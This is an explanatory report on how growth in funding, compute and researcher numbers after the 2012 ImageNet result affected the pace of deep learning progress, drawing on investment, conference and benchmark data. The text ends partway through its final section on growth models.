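# How growth in funding and researcher numbers affected the pace of deep learning progress

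## How could more money and more researchers speed up deep learning?

Deep learning is a method of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems out of neural networks with many layers. Most AI researchers had little interest in it until 2012, when a neural network won a prominent image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Over the following years, funding for the field and the number of people working in it both grew at least tenfold, and progress was fast. It is hard to tell how much of the progress came from that growth, because chips became cheaper and algorithms improved over the same years, and because each success brought in more money.

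### Neural networks and the 2012 ImageNet result

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units, or "neurons", that each compute an output from a weighted average of their inputs. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly over many examples, such as labeled photographs, to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers. In a network with several layers, it is not obvious which way to adjust a weight in the middle. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized in 1986, works this out by starting at the last layer and moving backwards with the chain rule of calculus. By the mid-1990s banks were using such networks to read checks. But the networks did badly on larger and more complex images, and many researchers moved on to other methods, as Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost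 everyone by surprise* recounts.

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labeled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her team released in 2009. From 2010 they ran a yearly contest on part of it, in which programs sorted images into 1,000 categories. The usual score was the share of images for which the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. Nobody entered a deep learning model in 2010 or 2011, and the best error rate in those years was 25.8%, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, named after its lead author. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. (Some accounts give 16.4%, which is the average of five networks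 without two others that had also trained on a larger set of images.)

AlexNet's design was similar to one that Yann LeCun had described in 1998. LeCun's network had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. Between the two, the supply of labeled images and computing power had grown. The Toronto team trained each network on 1.2 million images for five to six days, using two graphics cards of a kind that had gone on sale at about $500 each. By 2014 nearly all entries to the contest were deep learning models, and by 2015 the error rate had fallen by a further factor of three.

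AlexNet suggests that a breakthrough can be cheap when others have already paid for the data, chips and software it needs. Three people with two consumer graphics cards beat the rest of the field. Li's lab had paid online workers to look at the images, three people to each one, and nearly ran out of funds doing it. The chipmaker Nvidia had spent billions of dollars, by one account, on chips and on CUDA, the software that lets programmers use graphics chips for other calculations. Hardly any of that money was meant for deep learning, and Nvidia's chief executive was hoping for customers in weather simulation and oil exploration.

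### Units of progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so it doubles when a better method reaches the same result with half the operations. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year.

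Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows 4 times in a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3 times, effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12 times. A model trained at the end of the year is then as good as one trained with the previous year's methods and 12 times that year's compute. After a second year at the same rates, effective compute is 144 times its starting level. These rates are close to real ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for the largest models at about 5 times a year, and the gain in algorithmic efficiency at 2 to 6 times a year.

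The efficiency figure depends on the performance measure. A common one for language models is pretraining loss, which captures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. An estimate based on loss alone will therefore miss improvements to reinforcement learning.

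### What the money buys

Most directly, money buys larger training runs. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets", and a laboratory with money can buy more chips instead of waiting. This has limits. Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, recalls a 1990 undergraduate thesis on training one network with 64 processors, in the belief that this would be enough for interesting problems. Neural networks turned out to need about a million times the computing power of the day, a gap that no plausible research budget in 1990 would have closed. Two decades later, better chips had closed most of the gap, and Google's researchers could link many machines to train a network a hundred times larger than earlier ones.

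AI companies spend most of their research computing budget on work other than final training runs. Before a final run, they try out ideas on smaller models, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. The computing used to try out ideas is called experimental compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual computing operations.

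Experiments matter because researchers can rarely tell in advance which ideas will work. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, noted that faster hardware speeds up the search for algorithms by letting researchers run more, and more varied, experiments in a given time. Better algorithms can also speed up experiments. AlexNet's neurons used a simpler response function than usual, which in a small test cut the number of training steps needed to reach a given error to about a sixth. The Toronto team wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks without this function.

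Salaries pay for the people who have the ideas and run the experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researcher pay made up around a third of the cost of training models. Research effort, the total input to research, combines people and experimental compute, although some studies count only the people. Spending is an imperfect proxy for research effort because it also changes with prices, though Brundage mentions that studies of clean energy have used funding in this way. If a company doubles its researchers' pay and hires nobody, its spending rises but its research effort does not. Cunningham and colleagues would correct for this with a price index, but no ready-made index suits AI research, where the price of compute falls quickly and wages do not.

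Datasets took money too. Li first planned to have Princeton students label ImageNet but calculated that the job would take more than 18 years. Paying workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, cut that to two years.

When one organization pays to develop shared software, other researchers benefit too. Google released TensorFlow, a free toolkit for building neural networks, in 2015, and PyTorch followed in 2016. These toolkits work out the training calculations automatically, so a researcher can try an idea without writing that code by hand. In his essay, Dean credits them with speeding up the whole field. That is plausible, but he was head of research at Google when the essay appeared, and he gives no measurement of the effect.

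Chip design is the slowest way for funding to speed up deep learning. Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers and can work with rough arithmetic, so a chip that does only low-precision multiplication can fit more multipliers into the same area. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, which ran trained models but did not train them, was 10 to 100 times better than ordinary processors and graphics chips of its time in speed and in performance per watt. Nvidia began to adapt its own designs to deep learning, and venture capitalists funded many start-ups. A better training algorithm can be used in the next training run, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes, whereas a new chip must first be designed and manufactured. A rise in funding can therefore affect progress at several times.

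### Funding lies upstream of hardware and algorithms

People often ask whether progress came from funding, from hardware or from algorithms. The question puts a cause next to some of its own effects. Suppose a company runs chips worth D dollars for T seconds, and one dollar's worth of chips performs P operations per second. P is the price-performance of the chips. If the chips are always busy, training compute is D × P × T, and with algorithmic efficiency A,

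effective compute = D × P × T × A.

Suppose that in the earlier example of a twelvefold year, D tripled, P rose by a third, T stayed the same and A tripled (the numbers are invented). The product is 3 × 4/3 × 1 × 3 = 12. In this accounting, spending and algorithms contributed equally and chips contributed relatively little. But it probably understates the effect of funding, because D covers only the chips for the final run. At OpenAI in 2024, about nine-tenths of the money for research compute went to other things. Experiments and salaries enter the formula through A, if at all, and part of the rise in P comes from chipmakers competing for the field's business. With less funding, D would have been smaller immediately, and A and P would probably have grown more slowly afterwards.

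Even compute and algorithms are hard to separate. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) stresses that researchers need compute to develop and validate new algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from the growth of compute itself, because some improvements help mainly in large models. If so, money for larger runs raises both D and the measured value of A.

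Some of what deep learning relied on did not come from this funding. Backpropagation dates from before the boom, and video games paid for the early graphics chips. To judge the effect of funding, we would need to know what D, P and A would each have been with less money and fewer people, and we can't get that from the bookkeeping.

### Three claims about pace

"The surge sped up progress" can mean several things. Imagine a field in which effective compute triples every year.

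- The surge raised the level of progress. Effective compute gets a single tenfold boost and then goes on tripling as before. The field is about two years ahead of where it would have been and stays two years ahead.
- The surge raised the growth rate. Effective compute now quadruples every year, and the lead keeps widening. After ten years it is about 18-fold.
- The surge kept the growth rate from falling. Effective compute still triples every year, but with constant funding the yearly gain would have shrunk, perhaps to a doubling.

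On a chart with a logarithmic scale, steady growth appears as a straight line, a jump to a higher level as a step, and a higher growth rate as a bend. If a surge in funding and researchers only kept growth from slowing, the line stays straight and the surge's effect is invisible. Someone who sees funding grow tenfold with no bend in the line may conclude that the money achieved nothing, when most of the growth may have depended on it. This is plausible because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, steady growth in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

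Even if progress did speed up, that alone would not show whether more money was the cause. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This finding does not show how much sooner those models arrived because of the extra money.

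### Results attract money

Within months of the 2012 contest, Google paid $44 million for a company that consisted of Hinton and his two students. Nvidia's value grew from less than $10 billion that year to more than $3 trillion, mainly because of demand for chips to train neural networks. Epoch AI credits OpenAI with launching the boom in AI compute, and reports that fast growth in revenue and funding let OpenAI and its rival Anthropic expand their compute faster than the world's total compute grew. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a loop in which more capable systems earn more, the earnings pay for more compute and data, and these make the next systems more capable.

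Causation runs in both directions, so the fact that money and progress rose together is weak evidence of how much the money achieved. They would have risen together even if extra funding had no effect and investors merely followed success. Checking which rose first is of limited help, because investors may fund a field early in expectation of progress that was coming anyway. Cheaper chips also complicate the comparison, since they both improve results and make the field a better investment.

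A cleaner test would use a change in funding unrelated to how well deep learning was going, such as a cut to a government's whole science budget. The graphics chips behind AlexNet come fairly close, since Nvidia developed them for gamers when few people expected anything of neural networks. However, they only show how cheap computing helped a small group of researchers, which is different from the effect of a tenfold increase in researchers.

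## How much did funding and researcher numbers grow after 2012?

Private money for AI grew much faster than public money in the first years after the 2012 ImageNet contest. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*, last updated in 2017, estimated that equity deals with AI start-ups were worth about $5 billion in 2016 and were growing by around 50% a year. For public money, it used the US National Science Foundation's budget for Information and Intelligent Systems, the branch of computer science that includes AI. That budget grew by about 9% a year over two decades.

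The gap between start-up and NSF funding growth after 2012 was wider than these rates suggest. The start-up data come from the research firm CB Insights, which counted 160 deals in 2012 and 658 in 2016 and found that their value rose more than eightfold. AI Impacts spread this rise over five years, but 2012 and 2016 are only four years apart. Over four years, the money grew by nearly 70% a year and the number of deals by just over 40%. The NSF average covers 21 years and includes a 60% jump in 2003. Between 2012 and 2016, the budget rose only from $177 million to an estimated $195 million, or 2.5% a year. Both series are rough measures of funding for deep learning. CB Insights included companies that apply existing AI methods to health care or advertising, and the NSF budget funded two other areas besides AI.

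### Staff at the leading laboratories

Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at frontier laboratories, the few companies that train the most capable models, grew by a factor of 2 to 3 each year from 2023 to 2025. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, whom they also cite, found the same range for OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2024. At these rates, a company grows tenfold in between two and three and a half years. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed in 2012, so their growth cannot be measured from that year.

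Other headcounts give somewhat different rates. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts annual headcount growth at 2x for OpenAI, 2.4x for Anthropic and 1.4x for Google DeepMind. DeepMind may have grown more slowly because it was already large. It still had many more staff than either rival in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*. Epoch AI's headcounts give rates of 1.7x for OpenAI and 3x for Anthropic. Growth this fast can't last long. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* calculates that if Anthropic kept tripling every year, it would have 9.4 million employees in 2033, more than the entire US technology industry.

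Research staff probably grew more slowly than total staff, because Epoch AI found that the increase in job openings at the laboratories was concentrated in technical roles that help clients deploy AI. Staff numbers are also hard to compare across companies. Epoch AI's *AI companies* database is meant to count full-time, permanent employees and excludes part-time data contractors. Its Google figure covers only the main AI division, while its OpenAI figure includes many support workers whose counterparts at Google work in other departments.

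### Investment since 2013

The yearly AI Index from HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, has the longest series on private money. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), corporate investment in AI worldwide rose about fortyfold between 2013 and 2025. Investment more than doubled to $222 billion in 2020, when it first exceeded ten times its 2013 level. It reached $361 billion in 2021, fell by 44% over the next two years, and more than doubled again in 2025.

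These totals are rough. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development* puts investment in 2021 at about 30 times its 2013 level, whereas the newer Stanford series gives 25 times. Our World in Data adjusted its figures for inflation with the US consumer price index because there was no price index for AI. The adjusted figures therefore compare AI investment with what else the money could have bought, rather than measuring how much computing or research it bought.

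Much of the total never reaches researchers. In 2025 it included $214 billion of mergers and acquisitions, which went to the previous owners of the companies being bought. Private investment, which covers venture capital and similar deals, is a better guide to new funding. It came to $345 billion, but it also pays for products and data centers. Anysphere, which makes the coding assistant Cursor, raised $2.3 billion in one round that year. Private investment was also concentrated, with OpenAI's $40 billion round making up more than a tenth of the 2025 figure.

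The total also leaves out the researchers and chips that a company like Google pays for out of its own revenue, because it counts only capital that flows into AI companies through deals and share offerings. Google's capital expenditure in 2025 exceeded $150 billion. This omission matters for the early years as well, because large technology companies did much of the first hiring in deep learning. The private figures also exclude Chinese government funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

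Even at the laboratories, spending is a poor guide to the number of people. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in late 2026 spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI, faster than their estimated staff growth.

Public funding stayed small compared with private investment. Stanford HAI reports that the US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI-related contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. US private investment was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. European governments committed about $3.7 billion from 2013 to 2024. The United Kingdom provided $1.6 billion of that, 28% of it in 2024.

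### Conferences and papers

Attendance at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, is the best long record of researcher numbers. Around 600 scientists attended the first meeting in 1987, according to *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026). By 2012 attendance had reached 1,676 (NeurIPS, 2025), an average increase of about 4% a year. Growth then sped up gradually, to 19% in 2013, 29% in 2014 and 49% in 2015. Attendance reached 13,000 in 2019, having grown by an average of 34% a year since 2012.

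The 2020 meeting was online and drew 22,823 people, nearly 14 times as many as in 2012, but joining a video stream takes much less commitment than travelling to Lake Tahoe, as attendees did in 2012. When the conference returned to a physical venue in 2022, attendance was back below ten times the 2012 figure, and it didn't exceed that multiple again until 2024. About 26,400 people registered in 2025, fewer than a tenth of them for online attendance. Sokolov and Kogan put attendance for December 2026 at about 35,000. Part of that increase may come from easier travel, since the 2026 meeting was the first with three sites, in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026).

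The number of papers has grown even more. Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics, lists 90 accepted NeurIPS papers for 1987 and between 127 and 158 a year for 1990 to 1994. In 2026, the main track accepted 7,896. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted another 6,352 that year. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which deep learning researchers founded in 2013, accepted 5,355, more than in its first ten years combined.

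Submission counts include rejected papers, but they count some work more than once because researchers often send a rejected paper to the next conference. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that NeurIPS submissions more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, to 21,575. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting (ICLR, 2026).

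AI research as a whole grew far more slowly. Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 English-language AI publications in computer science in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. That total includes subjects such as logic and multi-agent systems, and it doesn't change when a researcher switches from writing about older statistical techniques to writing about neural networks. The number of deep learning papers must therefore have grown faster than the total, but how much faster can't be calculated from this count.

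Publication counts also miss research that companies don't publish. Companies working alone produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 but only 6 of the top 100 of 2024, while industry's share of notable new models kept growing. Companies may have been publishing less of their most important work while their staff was growing fast. But these figures exclude papers that companies co-wrote with universities, so their total contribution may have fallen less.

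### Which measures rose tenfold?

Corporate investment and NeurIPS attendance both passed ten times their starting levels in 2020. For attendance, 2024 was the first year with a physical meeting in which this happened. AI publications and the NSF budget grew by much less than tenfold.

| Measure | Start | End | Average growth per year | Tenfold rise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of AI start-up equity deals | about $0.6 billion (2012) | $5 billion (2016) | nearly 70% | Not by 2016 | AI Impacts |
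| Corporate AI investment | $14.6 billion (2013) | $581.7 billion (2025) | 36% | 2020 | Stanford HAI |
| NSF budget that includes AI | $177 million (2012) | $195 million (2016) | 2.5% | No | AI Impacts |
| NeurIPS attendance | 1,676 (2012) | 26,382 (2025) | 24% | 2020 online, 2024 with a physical meeting | NeurIPS |
| NeurIPS submissions | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 18% | Not within these years | NeurIPS |
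| AI publications | 102,000 (2013) | 258,000 (2024) | 9% | No | Stanford HAI |
| Frontier laboratory staff | 1 (2023, as an index) | 4 to 9 (2025) | 100–200% | Within two to three and a half years at this rate | Cunningham and colleagues |

It is fair to say that the number of researchers grew tenfold in the core of the field, but not in AI research in general. Estimates of what this growth achieved depend on which group is counted. If the same progress came from 2.5 times as many researchers, each doubling of research effort produced much more than if it took 16 times as many.

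None of these counts measures full-time research. A student who helps with a single paper and an engineer who runs experiments all year each count as one author. Conferences also attract recruiters and people who build products. If the newer attendees spend less of their time on research than those of 2012 did, research effort grew less than attendance. Very inclusive measures are of little use here. For example, the number of AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub grew from 1,549 in 2011 to about 5.6 million in 2025, but fewer than 4% of the 2025 projects had at least ten "stars", the site's equivalent of a bookmark.

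### Newcomers and researchers who switched

Some people who took up deep learning were new to machine learning, and others switched from different machine learning methods. Newcomers add to the total amount of research. Someone who switches brings experience, but leaves other work undone and needs time to learn the new methods.

Bao and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, studied how established researchers responded to the boom. They tracked the NeurIPS and ICML papers, up to 2022, of the 5,359 people who had published at either conference between 2003 and 2012. On average, these people had published their first paper more than a decade before the boom. For each researcher and year, Bao and Li scored how similar the text of the new papers was to that of the person's earlier ones, from 0 to 100, with a high score meaning that the researcher stuck to familiar subjects.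 They then tested whether the score predicted how many papers a person published and how well those papers ranked in citations against others from the same conference and year. They controlled for fixed differences between people and years, the person's results in the previous year, and the number and standing of their co-authors.

Before 2013, sticking to old subjects made no clear difference to citations. Afterwards, work that was ten points more similar to a researcher's old subjects ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations. Yet researchers who stuck to their subjects published more papers at the two conferences before and after 2013. Those who changed direction may have needed time to retrain, or they may have sent their deep learning papers to ICLR, which the measure of output did not cover. Long-standing teams and researchers with strong records adapted more slowly. The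 share of first-time co-authors rose after 2013, so teams seem to have changed direction partly by bringing in new people.

The penalty is small, and the full model explains only about 3% of the variation in citation rank. We also can't tell from the study what fraction of the 5,359 switched. Bao and Li could compute a similarity score only for the roughly 2,800 people with papers in more than one year, and they couldn't track those who stopped publishing at the two conferences. A low score means that someone's subject changed, but not necessarily to deep learning.

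Still, the size of the group limits how much of the later growth could have come from switching. ICLR had 18,054 reviewers in 2026. Even if all 5,359 had switched and were still reviewing, they would have made up no more than 30% of the total. ICLR's 2025 rules, which Bao and Li cite, required reviewers to have had a paper accepted at ICLR, NeurIPS or ICML. If the same rule applied in 2026, at least 70% of the reviewers would have first published at these conferences after 2012. Some of them had probably already done research in neighboring fields with their own conferences, such as computer vision.

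In the early years, though, established researchers could easily have accounted for most of the field, since NeurIPS had 2,581 attendees in 2014, fewer than half the number of people in Bao and Li's group. It seems plausible that deep learning grew at first mainly because established researchers switched to it, and later mainly because new researchers joined. The switches needed little new money for salaries, because universities and companies were already paying these people.

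### Companies and elite universities

Companies became interested in deep learning slightly before the ImageNet result. Microsoft tried neural networks for speech recognition in 2009 and put them into products in 2011, and Google followed in August 2012. But *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life* (Parloff, 2016) describes a hiring race set off by the ImageNet contest. Google hired Hinton and his two students, Facebook hired LeCun, and the Chinese search company Baidu hired Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google's own deep learning group. By 2016, a head of research at Microsoft was comparing offers to the best researchers with the pay of professional football players. Google went from two deep learning projects in 2012 to more than 1,000 in 2016 by its own count, which included work on products such as Gmail and Maps.

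Companies also bought start-ups. In 2016 Intel paid more than $400 million for Nervana Systems, which made technology for deep learning computations, and weeks later it bought another such firm, Movidius.

When Facebook hired LeCun, the field had as many people as before, but they could use more computing power and data, and they cost more to employ. Higher pay may draw more students into the field, but training them takes years.

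Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, measured which institutions gained from deep learning, using 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences. Some conferences covered AI, and others covered subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing, which deep learning had affected much less. Ahmed and Wahed used the record of the non-AI conferences to estimate how many papers each group of institutions would have published at AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off in 2012.

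The largest technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than this estimate, a large increase given that they averaged 23 papers a year per computer science conference. Universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more than estimated, while those ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. The firms wrote more papers on their own, and when they worked with universities, they mostly chose elite ones.

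Ahmed and Wahed attribute part of the divide to computing power, which firms had and most universities lacked. As evidence, they found that large technology firms wrote more about deep learning than even the elite universities did. Firms could also outbid universities for staff. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom large firms hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. That is few compared with the thousands of people at a conference, but each departure left a university with one fewer person to train new researchers.

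The estimates depend on the non-AI conferences being a fair comparison. If firms and elite universities moved people from software engineering into AI, and lower-ranked universities filled the places they left at software engineering conferences, the method would exaggerate both the gains of the first group and the losses of the second. The losses are also relative to the estimate, so they do not mean that lower-ranked universities published fewer AI papers than before 2012.

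## Did measured progress speed up as the field grew?

Deep learning improved quickly on fixed tests after 2012, but the pace did not visibly increase as more people joined the field. Broader measures show signs of acceleration, mostly in later years.

### The ImageNet contest as a small case

The ImageNet contest ran from 2010 to 2017 and provides a short record of both participation and results. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists the winning error rates for the first five years. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the later rates and the number of entries. The table leaves out entries that trained on outside images, so it lists AlexNet's error rate as 16.4%.

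| Year | Entries, all tasks | Winning error | Fall in percentage points | Share of remaining errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 35 | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | 15 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | 29 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 81 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | 123 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 157 | 3.6% | 3.1 | 46% |
| 2016 | 172 | 3.0% | 0.6 | 17% |
| 2017 | 115 | 2.3% | 0.7 | 23% |

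Entries grew sixfold between 2012 and 2016. The largest gain in percentage points came in 2012, while the largest gains as a share of the remaining errors came in 2014 and 2015. The year with the most entries, 2016, had the smallest gain in points, at less than one, and the second smallest as a share.

Once errors are rare, the share of errors removed is a fairer measure than the drop in percentage points. A model that goes from 4% to 2% makes half as many mistakes but gains only two points. After 2014, no winner could have matched AlexNet's gain of 9.4 points, because the error rate was already below 7%. The 2017 figure also understates the pace of progress, because that contest took place only nine months after the previous one. Removing 23% of errors in nine months corresponds to about 30% in a year, which is close to the average over the whole contest.

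The number of entries is a rough measure of effort, because the organizers added new tasks over the years, such as finding every object in a picture, and one team could enter several times. Counting teams gives a similar result. Six teams took part in 2012 and 36 in 2014, according to Russakovsky and colleagues, but the share of errors removed rose only from 36% to 43%.

Results from the first years are not strictly comparable, because the organizers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012. Chance explains little of the pattern. The test set was so large that the 99.9% confidence interval for the 2014 winner's result extended only about a quarter of a percentage point either way.

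### Besiroglu's study of 93 benchmarks

In a 2020 master's thesis, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, Tamay Besiroglu compared the growth of research effort with progress on 93 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The benchmarks came from computer vision, natural language processing and machine learning on graphs, which deals with networks of linked items such as the atoms in a molecule. Besiroglu measured effort by counting the unique authors who published in each subfield, using the journal index Web of Science and the preprint server arXiv.

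According to Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, the number of authors in computer vision rose about tenfold, but the rate of progress, for which Besiroglu had 56 measures, did not visibly increase. The other two subfields showed the same pattern, so research productivity (the rate of progress divided by research effort) must have fallen.

Besiroglu's estimates of the fall in research productivity range from 4% to 26%, depending on the subfield and the statistical model. These numbers make sense only as yearly rates, because a tenfold rise in effort over ten years, with no change in the rate of progress, would cut productivity by 90% in total, or about 21% a year. After a decade, a yearly fall of 4% would leave about two-thirds of the original productivity, and a fall of 26% would leave about one-twentieth.

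The model contains two opposed effects. The duplication effect is the loss when researchers working at the same time pursue the same ideas. Against it stands the help that researchers get from earlier discoveries, such as better methods to build on. A standard way to write this in growth economics is

yearly gain = c × E^λ × S^φ,

where E is research effort, S is the level of performance reached so far and c is a constant. When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the gain, because some of them duplicate each other's work. A positive φ means that earlier discoveries make new ones easier. To get a growth rate, we divide the gain by S, which leaves c × E^λ × S^(φ−1). If φ equals 1, a constant number of researchers can keep up steady exponential growth. If φ is below 1, the help from earlier discoveries is too weak for that, and steady growth takes more and more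 researchers.

Suppose that effort rises tenfold and the growth rate does not change. If λ = 1, there is no duplication, and the whole tenfold loss of productivity comes from ideas becoming harder to find (φ is too low). If λ = 0.5, the tenfold rise in effort has the effect of only a 3.2-fold rise (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2). Duplication then accounts for a factor of about 3.2 in the lost productivity, and ideas becoming harder to find accounts for another factor of about 3.2. These values of λ are invented. In practice, the two explanations are hard to tell apart because effort and performance both rose fairly steadily over the same years.

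Counting authors could overstate growth in research effort because it ignores how much each person contributes. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020) found that new authors wrote fewer preprints per person than established ones in every year from 2001 to 2019. If the pace of progress was constant and actual effort rose fivefold instead of tenfold, productivity fell by 80% instead of 90%.

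But a count of authors leaves out computing power. Training compute for notable models doubled about every 18 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022). If experimental compute grew at a similar rate, total research input grew much more than tenfold, and productivity fell further than Besiroglu's count of people implies.

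Preprints per person, another measure of productivity, rose among established authors over the same period, with a peak in 2013. But researchers can write more papers without improving their models any faster, so this rise is weak evidence against Besiroglu's result.

### Do benchmarks hide an acceleration?

A benchmark saturates when the best models score close to the maximum. After that, scores barely move however fast the field advances. If many of Besiroglu's benchmarks were nearly saturated by the late 2010s, they would have hidden an acceleration and exaggerated the fall in productivity.

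ImageNet shows how quickly saturation can happen. In 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues judged the contest "far from saturated", even when they took the best result any team had achieved in each category. By that measure, accuracy was perfect in 121 of the 1,000 categories but only 59% in the hardest. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), ResNet, the 2015 winner, was the first model to make fewer errors than a trained person. Li and Deng's *Where have we been?* (2017) puts the human error rate at 5.1%. The organizers retired the image-classification task in 2017.

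Scores kept rising on tasks with more room for improvement. In object detection, where programs must find and label every object in a picture, the winning score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.23 in 2013 to 0.44 in 2014, 0.66 in 2016 and 0.73 in 2017. Better methods explain most of the gain from 2013 to 2014. Russakovsky and colleagues compared results for the same systems on the 2013 training set and the larger 2014 one, and found that the extra images added only 0.03 to 0.04.

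Some evidence suggests that saturation was not a general problem. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* fitted a model in which each new record improves on the last by a shrinking amount. Machine learning benchmarks were still improving faster than the model predicts for benchmarks near their lowest achievable error. This result depends on the assumption that improvements shrink according to a power law, and Epoch AI calls the evidence tentative.

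The same model predicts that about one improvement in fifty will be more than ten times as large as recent ones. AlexNet's gain in 2012 was only about four times the previous year's. A jump of that size could occur without any lasting change in the pace, so it takes several years of faster progress to establish an acceleration.

Another objection is that researchers moved to tasks the benchmarks did not cover. By 2017, Li and Deng were describing a shift from naming objects to answering questions about whole scenes, and other groups had built similar datasets for medical scans, satellite images and music. A researcher who worked on medical scans could count as a computer vision author without contributing to scores on older tests.

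Clancy considers this kind of objection for corn, where research effort rose between sixfold and more than twentyfold while yields grew at a steady rate. Some of that research was on resistance to pests or drought, which yield figures don't measure. But research would have stayed as productive as ever only if the share devoted to yields had fallen by 83% to 95%, and Clancy does not believe it did.

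For a tenfold rise in effort, the required fall is 90%. A fall that large is more plausible in machine learning than in corn, because machine learning gained new areas of application within a few years. But the 93 benchmarks cover many tasks, probably including some of the newer ones. The objection may explain a good part of the measured fall in productivity, but probably not all of it.

### An index that adds new tasks

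A broader index can include new tasks as they appear. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, built one from 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset. It rises when a model sets a new record on an existing combination and when a new combination appears. Combinations on which more researchers have reported results get more weight.

This index doubled about every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk report that their various measures grew exponentially at roughly constant rates over long periods, but that the index, patents and scores on standard tests all grew faster in recent years. Besiroglu's flat trend could therefore be partly due to using a fixed set of tests.

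However, an index of this kind has the opposite weakness. When more people join a field, they create more benchmarks and break more minor records, which raises the index even if the typical model improves no faster. Between 2012 and 2025, attendance at the NeurIPS conference took, on average, a little over three years to double, growing almost as fast as the index. The similarity may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if the index partly measured the number of researchers.

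Paper and patent counts cover a longer period but have the same weakness. Both doubled roughly every ten years over about five decades, according to Douglas and Verstyuk, but since 2012 patents have grown about as fast as the index. Companies with more researchers file more patents, so this increase shows that the field was more active, but it is only indirect evidence that methods were improving faster.

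The long record includes two periods of reduced funding, known as "AI winters", in 1974–1980 and roughly 1987–2000. Douglas and Verstyuk see nothing unusual in either. This is only weak evidence that funding matters little, because their data before 2000 have one point per decade, and a six-year slump could easily fall between two points.

### Constant gains and constant growth

Whether productivity fell depends on what researchers should be expected to achieve. Clancy illustrates this with cooks who each invent one recipe a year. Ten cooks add ten recipes every year, which is a 10% increase when there are 100 recipes and a 1% increase when there are 1,000. The growth rate falls even though each cook is as productive as before.

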